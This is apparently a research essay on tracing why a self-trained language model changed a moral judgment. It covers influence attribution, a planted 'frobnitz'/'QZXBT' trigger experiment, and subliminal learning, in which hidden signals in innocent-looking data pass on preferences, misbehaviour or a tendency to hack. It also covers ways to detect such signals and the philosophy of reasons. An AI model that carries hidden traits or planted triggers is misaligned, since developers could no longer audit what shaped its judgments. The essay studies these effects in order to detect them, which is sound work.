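The matrix $A$ is the factor $I - \eta H$ from MAGIC. $B$ represents the change in the data, which occurs because the weights at the start of a round determine what the model generates during that round. In a game about landing a spacecraft, researchers found outputs that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run.

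They tested the method on two simulated robots by removing groups of outputs from training, then retraining with newly generated data. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the data term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the data term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the influence across rounds helped, but including the data term made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect through generated data is often small, and they prove a bound on it that grows slowly with the number of rounds. However, the test covered only two rounds, so the data had little time to change. The scores could also have stayed the same if the effect was larger but the estimate of it was very noisy. The bound assumes that the learning rate shrinks from round to round, and Liu and colleagues warn that the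 effect may not always be small. When a model is trained in a loop on its own moral arguments, each round can reinforce the habits of the last, so I would not assume that results from two rounds of robot training apply.

### A test with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution could find a cause he had planted. He trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps, some answers earned a bonus for containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce it when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of random answers had no effect,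 so the answers that earned the bonus were a real cause of the behaviour.

Among the training steps in which the model had learned something, no method did noticeably better than chance at finding the answers that had earned the bonus. Across all steps, between 38% and 42% of the answers that gradient methods ranked highest had earned it, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without considering the behaviour, gave almost the same result. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so the bonus created larger gradients by making rewards unequal.

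Scoring individual answers was not reliable either. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked an answer with the nonsense word above one without it, after adjusting for each answer's fluency as scored by the model. Across five sets of answers from three training runs, the result ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. For one trained model, a positive result became null with a new set of answers.

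The gradient of the nonsense word alone was more consistent. In all three runs, it pointed in the same general direction as the query's gradient, provided that the query used the word as it appeared in real answers. This small study tested only one artificial word, but it suggests that developers might trace the word "must" more easily than an argument. An argument from reliance can span several sentences and be worded differently each time, so there is no single token to follow.

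### Records and reruns

Nautiyal's logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text) of the original training answers, so he could not score those answers and had to generate new ones. Developers who want to attribute a change to a self-training loop need to decide what to save before the loop starts.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights, optimiser state, learning rates and batch order | To replay the training for the direct term |
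| The full text of every prompt and answer, including rejected answers | To calculate gradients and check what the answers argued |
| Each answer's probability and the sampling settings | To estimate how a change in the weights would alter later texts |
| Every judgment, with the judge's reasoning, the order of the pair and the weights used | To separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge |
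| The final advantages, after ties and the length penalty | To know how strongly each answer affected the weights |

With these records, developers could also measure the two terms by retraining. They would remove a group of arguments from the first round, then continue training in two separate runs. In one, the model would train on the later texts from the original run, which gives the direct effect. In the other, it would write and judge new texts, which gives the total effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the effect through generated data. Each DeepMind run took about 24 hours on 32 accelerator chips, so repeating the original run and both alternatives with ten seeds each would take up to 30 days on the same hardware.

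Suppose removing the arguments that appeal to reliance lowered final support by 0.02 when the later texts stayed the same, and by 0.10 when the model wrote new ones. Most of the effect of these arguments would then have come through the later ones they led the model to write.

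## Can self-written text pass on a stance that it does not express?

The suspected causes of a changed judgment have so far all been visible in the training text: an argument, a firm tone, or a word such as "must". But a model's text can also change another model's preferences without mentioning them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. If it extends to moral judgments, the 1,000 critiques might have raised support for the judgment about promises through something no reader could find in them.

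### The owl experiment

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune the student, which never sees the instruction, on the remaining numbers. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, students in the original study by Cloud and colleagues chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did without this training. Cloud and colleagues also found that a teacher fine-tuned to misbehave passed on its misbehaviour through numbers.

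A proper control is another student trained on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction, because neutral text can also shift a model's preferences. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues found that the animals a model already named most often fluctuated most during training on neutral text (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026). A judgment that starts at 0.40 support may fluctuate in a similar way.

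### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning works best when the teacher and student have the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, with such a pair, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

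A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has slightly different weights, $\theta_0 + \delta$. Their outputs on any text then differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

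The step can therefore never point away from the teacher. Number sequences and moral critiques give different matrices $J$, but this holds for both. If the student had started from unrelated weights, the gap between the outputs would reflect every difference between the two models, and the step could point either way.

The theorem doesn't predict how much any particular behaviour will change. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher and student have identical weights and differ only in their instructions.

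A model that trains on its own critiques automatically shares a base with their writer. But there must also be a difference to pass on, and there is none if the earlier checkpoint wrote the critiques without special instructions and its developers kept them all. Including a constitution in the instructions creates a difference. *It's Just a Small Weapon* did this and deleted the constitution before training, so it has the same structure as the owl experiment.

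Selecting existing text can also transfer a bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a method that does this by choosing pairs from a preference dataset. A judge's scores can transfer a bias too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had students write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge that preferred a certain animal. The students' preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable experiments. The effects were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative probability of two animal names. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family, but a model that judges its own moral arguments is as closely related to its judge as possible.

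### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as it could. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. When the teacher was told to love dolphins, this copy chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on an uninstructed teacher's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls.

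The teachers then paraphrased insults to their favourite animals, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. So in principle, a critique that condemns a broken promise could make a model more lenient if its writer was told to be lenient.

However, the significance tests measure variation between questions, not between training runs, and Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that no humans validated the paraphrases. The content of the paraphrases also has little effect on a model's opinions. Even the uninstructed teacher's paraphrases of the insults did not make students like dolphins less. Critiques, by contrast, argue for a verdict, so their content may well affect a student more than a hidden signal does.

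### Where the signal is and how it works

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, a model writing a critique might begin a sentence with "Still" under one constitution and with "However" under another. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that excluding these positions from training removes most of the transfer.

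*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how learning to predict numbers can change a model's favourite animal. The teacher's instruction acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. The paper estimates this vector as the difference between the average activations with the trait instruction and with a neutral one. The student can predict the teacher's numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction. Since this direction also affects what the model writes about animals, the student acquires the preference too.

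Interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding the direction to a teacher that had not been given the instruction produced transfer. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. Models represent the same trait in different directions, so the account also explains why transfer between different models is difficult.

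Blank and colleagues found that the preference transferred only with low-rank training such as LoRA, but Amjith and colleagues found evidence of transfer with full fine-tuning too. They trained students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, then used the students to process prompts for an image generator, which produced more cats.

### Related traits and opposite attitudes

The student's largest change may not be in the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on text from a teacher with trait $z$ changed the probability of every possible answer $z'$:

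$$\text{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}\right].$$

A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 900 cases covering traits such as colours, animals and cities, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own 75.3% of the time. In 56.4% of cases, a trait from the same group, such as a similar colour, gained more. The results still suggest some transfer, because the teacher's own trait gained the most out of 30 in about 25% of cases, compared with 3% expected by chance.

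If moral traits form similar groups, a model instructed to value loyalty could write text that makes a student model stricter about promises. Developers who looked only for instructions or text about promises would miss the source.

A moral stance also has a direction, for or against, which subliminal learning doesn't always preserve. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered much more with the colour crimson. Students of the crimson-hating teacher named it as their favourite 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of the crimson-loving teacher. A hidden signal about promises might therefore make a model mention promises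 more often without making it stricter about them.

### Looking for the trait in the weights

If the text looks innocent, developers can examine what training did to the weights. The *weight lens* of Amjith and colleagues scores each candidate word $w$ by how strongly the weight changes point towards it:

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert\hat\tau_w^\top\,\Delta W_m\rVert^2.$$

$\Delta W_m$ is the change in one of the model's weight matrices, and $\hat\tau_w$ is the direction that represents the word in the base model. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the misses were close, such as "kitten" ranking above "cat". For students of teachers without a trait, the lens ranked these words no better than chance.

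The lens showed attitudes less clearly. For 19 students of teachers that hated something, an adjusted version of the lens always ranked "disgusting" first. When the candidates were phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl", the correct phrase came first for 11 of the 19. The lens would probably find "promise" in the promise model, but this would not reveal a hidden signal, because the critiques openly discuss promises.

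Egan and colleagues don't need a list of candidate words. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write several datasets on different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills learned differ from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

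$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 4 and 6 along an unrelated skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are 0.02 and about 2.67, and the two movements are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait direction.

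Egan and colleagues report that STIFLE recovered planted animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so developers have to amplify the direction and observe how the model's behaviour changes. STIFLE also assumes that the trait is unnecessary for the tasks. Critiques about promises depend on a stance on promises, so developers would need the instructed model to write other text, such as code or mathematics.

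### When model-written text works and human text does not

The wording of model-written text may also matter when the writer and student are unrelated. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the harmful personas that bad advice can bring out. They identified internal features that, when amplified, made four open-weight models misbehave, then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top-ranked documents included descriptions of villains and accounts of domination.

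The researchers tested whether such content could cause the misbehaviour by selecting documents for three of the features and writing a matching prompt for each document. In one version of the training data, GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the human text while preserving its content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and response. The table shows how often two Gemma models gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

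| Training responses | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from flagged documents | 4.58% | 2.29% |
| Model-written, based on flagged documents | 10.42% | 6.25% |
| Model-written, based on random documents | 3.96% | 3.75% |

Training on the human text also made 32% of the larger model's answers and 73% of the smaller model's answers incoherent, compared with 10% and 16% for the model-written responses based on the same documents. The human text may therefore have failed because it trained a chatbot to answer like a web page. Vetter and colleagues conclude that response structure or model-generated phrasing matters, but acknowledge that they have not separated the two. A test with human-written answers in the usual chatbot format could separate them. The rewriting may also have changed the content, since GPT-4o-mini could have written something more plainly harmful than the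 original.

They attribute the larger share of the effect to the flagged content. This fits Gemma 3, which gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time after training on random documents and 10.42% after training on flagged ones. It fits Gemma 2 less well, because random documents alone produced more than half of the effect in that model. The writer was an OpenAI model and the students were Google models, so these results don't depend on a shared base model as the owl experiment does.

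An argument in the promise critiques might therefore change the model's judgment only when a model has written it in a familiar answer format. Developers could test this by having people write the same arguments at the same length and in the same layout.

### What a reader of the flagged critiques could miss

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested whether attribution, which doesn't depend on whether a text looks relevant, can find hidden signals. The tests covered three gradient-based methods, including EK-FAC, on three models. Methods that worked for some combinations of model and preference failed for others, and the researchers found no consistent explanation.

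An attribution method could find the right critiques and still mislead the people who read them. If it flags a list of random numbers as the cause of a love of owls, readers can easily see that the numbers' meaning doesn't explain the effect. But if it flags 300 critiques that argue soundly from reliance, readers would accept that argument as a sufficient explanation, even if the change had come from small word choices that the constitution had influenced.

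Gradients might reveal a stance that the text does not express. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the gradients of data from a steered teacher model correlated with the teacher's steering vector. Developers could estimate the direction that their constitution adds to the activations and look for critiques whose gradients match it. However, a critique that openly argued for the constitution's values might match it too.

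### Having another model paraphrase the critiques

A more direct control is to keep the arguments and replace the wording. A model from a different family would restate each critique's premises, reasoning and verdict without seeing the constitution. People would check that the paraphrases preserved the arguments, and developers would train the earlier checkpoint separately on the original and paraphrased critiques, with several seeds for each. The original model should not paraphrase the critiques with the constitution still in its instructions, since Gisler and colleagues showed that paraphrasing can itself add a preference.

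If support rises from 0.40 to 0.62 with the originals but only to 0.47 with the paraphrases, the original wording accounts for 0.15 of the 0.22 shift. That 0.15 could come from the wording's visible tone, a hidden signal, or both. A third version, paraphrased by the earlier checkpoint without the constitution, would help separate these causes if readers rated its tone the same as that of the originals. If support still reached only 0.47, the missing 0.15 would probably depend on traces of the constitution rather than the model's usual phrasing.

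If paraphrasing the text made no difference, that would not by itself show that the arguments were responsible, because the evidence on whether paraphrasing removes hidden signals is mixed. The importance of a shared base model suggests that paraphrasing by a model from another family should remove much of the signal. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait in many cases after paraphrasing, but they paraphrased only the prompts, not the teacher's answers. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a related effect survived even when another model paraphrased every training sample. Gisler and colleagues note that in earlier work by the same group, the text still contained associations with the trait after filtering, so its ordinary meaning may have carried some of the effect through the paraphrase.

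### Has anyone tested a moral stance?

No published study seems to have tested whether subliminal learning can change a model's judgment on an ordinary moral question. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) comes close, since one of its target behaviours is siding with a superior civilisation against humanity. Results for other complex behaviours vary. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a tendency to hack in an agentic task did transfer, but that the effect was sensitive to the precise set-up. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer misalignment.

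A dataset of 1,000 critiques may also be too small to pass on a stance. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. But a small dataset doesn't rule out transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 mathematics solutions, and the average probability that a Gemma model would name the teacher's animal rose by 13.3 percentage points. For their other four models, the rise was about one point or less. Their filter removed only explicit mentions of the animal, so some hints may have remained.

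Developers could test the promise model directly by having it write mathematics solutions with the constitution in its instructions. They would remove any solution with moral content, train one copy of the earlier checkpoint on the rest and another on solutions written without the constitution, and compare the two copies' support. If the first copy reached 0.46 and the second stayed at 0.40, the constitution would have changed the model's moral stance even though the training text contained no moral arguments.

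## Would a correct trace show that the model changed its judgment for a good reason?

Suppose developers have ruled out tone, layout and hidden signals, and a perfect attribution method shows that the arguments from reliance raised the model's support from 0.40 to 0.62. They would know what caused the change, but not whether the model now condemns broken promises for a good reason, because an argument can cause a judgment without supporting it.

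### Causes, reasons and good reasons

A cause of a judgment is anything that helped to bring it about. The learning rate is a cause, because the model would still score 0.40 if the rate had been zero, but it is not a reason to condemn a broken promise. A reason for which someone holds a judgment is a consideration, good or bad, that the judgment is based on. A justifying reason is a consideration that actually supports the judgment, even if the person who holds the judgment has never thought of that consideration.

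Many philosophers once denied that reasons could be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Donald Davidson was mainly responsible for changing their minds, with his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He points out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A driver about to turn has a reason to raise his arm as a signal, but he may raise it only to wave to a friend. Davidson argues that the driver acts on his reason to signal only if that reason causes him to raise his arm.

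Such a reason need not be good. Davidson's example is a man who starts a war in order to end all wars. This intention explains what he did, even though his belief that the war would end all wars was false.

*Reasons for Action* (2011) rejects the causal account, holding that it has made the role of an agent's own reasons harder to understand, and offers a different account. Attribution is most useful if Davidson is right that reasons are causes, since a method that finds only causes could not find reasons that aren't causes.

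A similar question arises about beliefs. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates it with Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds complicated evidence that proves the client's innocence. He sees that the proof is correct, but the crime is so horrible that the proof alone could not have overcome his wish to see the client blamed. Lehrer thinks the lawyer can still know from the evidence that his client is innocent. Alvin Goldman disagrees, because the belief comes solely from the cards. A model could be in a similar position if it can write a sound argument from reliance when asked but bases its verdict on something else.

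A bad argument can also change a model's judgment. Suppose all 300 critiques argue that wrong acts upset people, that the broken promise upset the friend, and that it was therefore wrong. This is a fallacy, because people can also be upset when they lose a fair game. If support rises to 0.62 with this argument and stays at 0.40 without it, the argument caused the change. If the model has come to condemn whatever upsets someone, the argument may even be its reason for now condemning broken promises, but the argument still doesn't justify that judgment.

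### Arguments that work in the wrong way

A sound argument can cause the change even if its soundness makes no difference to what the model learns. Suppose the argument from reliance led the earlier checkpoint to end each critique with "so breaking the promise was wrong", and training then taught the model only to repeat this verdict. Without the argument, the critiques would have ended differently and support would have stayed at 0.40, so the argument was a cause. But training on the verdicts alone would also have raised support to 0.62.

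Philosophers call this kind of causal route deviant. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief both gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an action "in the right way", and despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

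Theories of the basing relation face the same problem, and some of the proposed solutions suggest what to look for in a model. Kevin McCain, for example, requires a reason to be a direct cause of the belief. On this view, a training text could never be a reason for the model's verdict, because it affects the verdict only through the weights. The reason would have to be something present when the model answers, such as an internal representation of the fact that the friend relied on the promise.

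Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia can't remember where they learned it. On some accounts, the belief is still based on its forgotten source, while on others it can be based only on reasons the person still has. An attribution method finds this kind of source for a model's judgment, but finding out whether the model still relies on an argument from that source requires examining the finished model.

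Other theories require the person to regard the reason as a good one. On some of them this is enough, but the encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Ezekiel, a cult follower, accepts his leader's claim that believing in God is a good reason for everything else Ezekiel believes. This does not make his other beliefs become based on his belief in God. Similarly, developers could train a model to cite reliance whenever someone asks about a promise, and its verdicts might still not depend on reliance.

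*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* combines the two requirements: the reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person takes it to support the belief. It is hard to tell whether a language model takes one statement to support another. John Turri's proposal is easier to apply. He requires the causal link to manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. A habit shows up in many cases, so developers can look for it by changing the facts and asking the model again.

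### Does the origin of a judgment matter?

Some philosophers treat the history of a judgment as evidence about whether it is justified. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced people's moral judgments, such as the judgment that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Street argues that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, and selection had no connection with them, our judgments could be true only by luck.

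One reply is that natural selection favoured people who could grasp moral truths. Street prefers a simpler explanation, that making certain moral judgments led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not the judgments were true. She argues that reflection can't correct for this influence, because we can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which selection has also influenced. She considers it implausible that most of our moral judgments are mistaken, so she rejects the idea that moral truths are independent of our attitudes.

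In the DeepMind experiment, rewards for moral arguments made a model more consistent but no better at identifying the moral of a fable. If that model then reviews its new judgments, it uses weights that the same rewards changed.

On the opposite view, only the merits of the conclusion matter. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* cites two replies along these lines. Derek Parfit replies that pain is bad even if evolution caused us to think so, and Ronald Dworkin asks why we shouldn't count the agreement between evolution and morality as luck. By this reasoning, nothing in the training records could make a good argument worse, so developers should decide whether breaking the promise was wrong by thinking about the friend and her lost plans.

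Street objects that such replies assume the judgments in question. Vavova grants that the replies look suspicious and compares them to the reasoning of a dogmatist who dismisses all contrary evidence because he already knows he is right.

But Vavova also argues, against Street, that we need some idea of what the moral truth is to show that evolution leads us away from it. If every moral belief is in doubt, we have nothing to compare our judgments with. In a passage Vavova quotes, Street herself accepts that we can't judge a belief from facts about its origin without further premises about what counts as a good reason for it.

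This difficulty is less serious for the promise model, because developers doubt only one of its judgments and can check it against moral judgments that the training did not affect. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) notes that several philosophers, including Vavova, doubt that debunking arguments can succeed even with such narrow targets. But developers, unlike anyone speculating about evolution, can measure what their training process does.

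Suppose people agree about a set of broken promises, half of them wrong and half excusable. Let $a$ be the share of the wrong ones that a model condemns, and $b$ the share of the excusable ones. When the model condemns a case from this set, the probability that the act was wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{condemned}) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the earlier checkpoint condemns 60% of the wrong cases and 20% of the excusable ones, this probability is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. If the later checkpoint condemns 90% and 85%, it falls to $0.9/1.75 \approx 0.51$. The later model condemns more of the wrong acts, but its condemnation is now barely any evidence that an act is wrong. Any particular condemnation may still be correct. Calculating $a$ and $b$ requires moral assumptions about which acts are wrong, which is Vavova's point.

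Parfit and Dworkin's approach seems right to me for a promise that the developers have already thought through. If they have good grounds for condemning it, the model's history doesn't change those grounds. But developers also want to know whether they can rely on the model in cases they haven't examined. If training rewarded the model for firm wording, they have a reason to doubt its judgment in those cases, although comparing $a$ with $b$ is a more direct check.

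### Changing a premise

A third view concerns how a judgment responds to reasons. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1998) developed this idea to explain when people are responsible for what they do. It distinguishes recognising a reason from reacting to it, and sets a higher standard for recognition. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) explains that a responsible person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, but need only react in one possible situation to a sufficient reason to act otherwise.

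Coates and Swenson illustrate why the pattern matters with the example of a man considering a Super Bowl ticket. He sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He is right about $1,000 without understanding what is bad about a high price. Likewise, a single changed verdict about a promise would not show that a model understands reliance.

A model can also recognise a reason without reacting to it. It might mention that the friend had released the promiser, which suggests that it recognised the reason, but still condemn the promiser. For moral judgments, we should require a model to react to reasons in more situations than Fischer and Ravizza do, since a verdict that responded to the facts in only one possible situation would be of little use.

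Their approach leads to a simple test, in which developers change one premise of a case, keep the rest of the wording, and see whether the verdict changes as it should. It also fits the dispositional account of the basing relation that Bondy (2017) describes in *Epistemic basing relation*. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason.

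Let $f_\theta(c)$ be the model's average support for "breaking the promise was wrong" in case $c$, and let $c_p$ be the same case with premise $p$ altered. The model's response to the premise is

$$r_\theta(p) = f_\theta(c) - f_\theta(c_p).$$

The effect of training on this response is $r_{\text{after}}(p) - r_{\text{before}}(p)$. The table gives invented scores for two models that developers might train from the same earlier checkpoint.

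| What the case states about the friend | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had turned down other plans | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| She had turned down other plans by phone | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| She had turned down a week's paid work | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| She had made no other plans | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| She had released him from the promise | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

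Both models show the original shift of 0.22, and a perfect trace could attribute both shifts to the same 300 critiques, but only Model B has learned to treat reliance and release as reasons. Model A's support rose by 0.21 to 0.24 whatever the friend had done. Its response to the release is only $0.62 - 0.60 = 0.02$, down from 0.04 before training, while Model B's is $0.62 - 0.15 = 0.47$.

The phone call is a control because it changes the text without changing anything relevant to the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits changed about as many verdicts as repeating the question did, so a relevant premise should have a clearly larger effect than a trivial edit. Developers should also test each premise in several wordings. Model B may have learned only that the word "released" goes with milder verdicts. If so, it would not give a milder verdict when the friend said "don't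 worry about coming" instead.

When Fischer and Ravizza ask how the mechanism behind an action would respond to other reasons, they hold that mechanism fixed. For a model, this means using the same weights, prompt format and reasoning setting for every version of a case.

Developers can apply the same test to an argument. They could show the model a firmly worded critique that relies on the friend's lost plans, and change only the case, so that she had made no plans. A model that follows the argument should find the critique less convincing. If the critique raises the model's support just as much as when the premise was true, the model is probably responding to the verdict or the wording.

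A model can pass the test even if its reasons are bad. For example, a model that condemned breaking a promise only when the promise was made to a rich person would respond reliably to a premise about wealth.

### Can emotional language reveal a moral fact?

It may be too narrow to count only the argument as a good reason for changing a judgment. Sentimentalists such as David Hume hold that moral judgment depends on feelings such as sympathy and indignation. Defenders of moral perception hold that people can sometimes see that an act is cruel without inferring it from premises. Either could say that a vivid description of the friend waiting alone in the rain conveys what was wrong with breaking the promise better than the statement that she relied on it. Developers who removed such language from the critiques might therefore be removing evidence that breaking the promise was wrong.

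Some theories of the basing relation allow a belief to rest on something other than an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one by Marshall Swain that counts perceptual states as reasons. However, the same entry lists strong emotions among the things that can make a causal chain deviant. Emotion can help someone notice a relevant fact, but it can also produce a judgment that the facts do not support.

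The objection is therefore right that an effect of emotional language isn't necessarily spurious. In the animal-welfare experiment, for example, some of the emotion words described an animal in distress, which is a reason to help it. We can't tell from the vocabulary alone whether an influence is spurious.

But if vivid language works by revealing a fact, its effect should depend on that fact. Developers could write a vivid and a plain version of each of two cases, one in which the friend waited in the rain and one in which she had cancelled the meeting and stayed at home. Both vivid versions would describe the dark street and the cold rain in the same words. If vividness raises support by 0.12 when she was waiting and by 0.01 when she was at home, the result fits the view that the description helps the model take account of her situation. If it raises support by 0.12 in both cases, the language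 is a spurious correlate.

The test doesn't require moral facts that exist apart from our feelings, though a sentimentalist may object that without them feelings have nothing to track. Sentimentalists, too, can distinguish fitting feelings from misplaced ones, such as anger at a man who missed the meeting because a car had hit him. Ordinary facts about who waited and who was hurt are enough to make that distinction.

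The sentimentalist's defence also may not extend to language models. Vivid writing affects people partly by making them feel something, and a model may feel nothing. If so, someone who thinks moral judgment requires feeling would have to say that the model makes no moral judgments, whether arguments or emotional words affect its answers. The test would still show whether those answers fit the facts of the case.

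Emotional language can mislead even when it is accurate, because it can make a small harm seem worse than a serious one. To test for this, developers could show the model two broken promises, one that mildly disappointed a friend and one that lost a friend a week's pay. They would describe the first vividly and the second plainly, ask which was worse, then swap the styles and ask again. If the model chose the vividly described case both times, the emotional language would be overriding the difference in harm.
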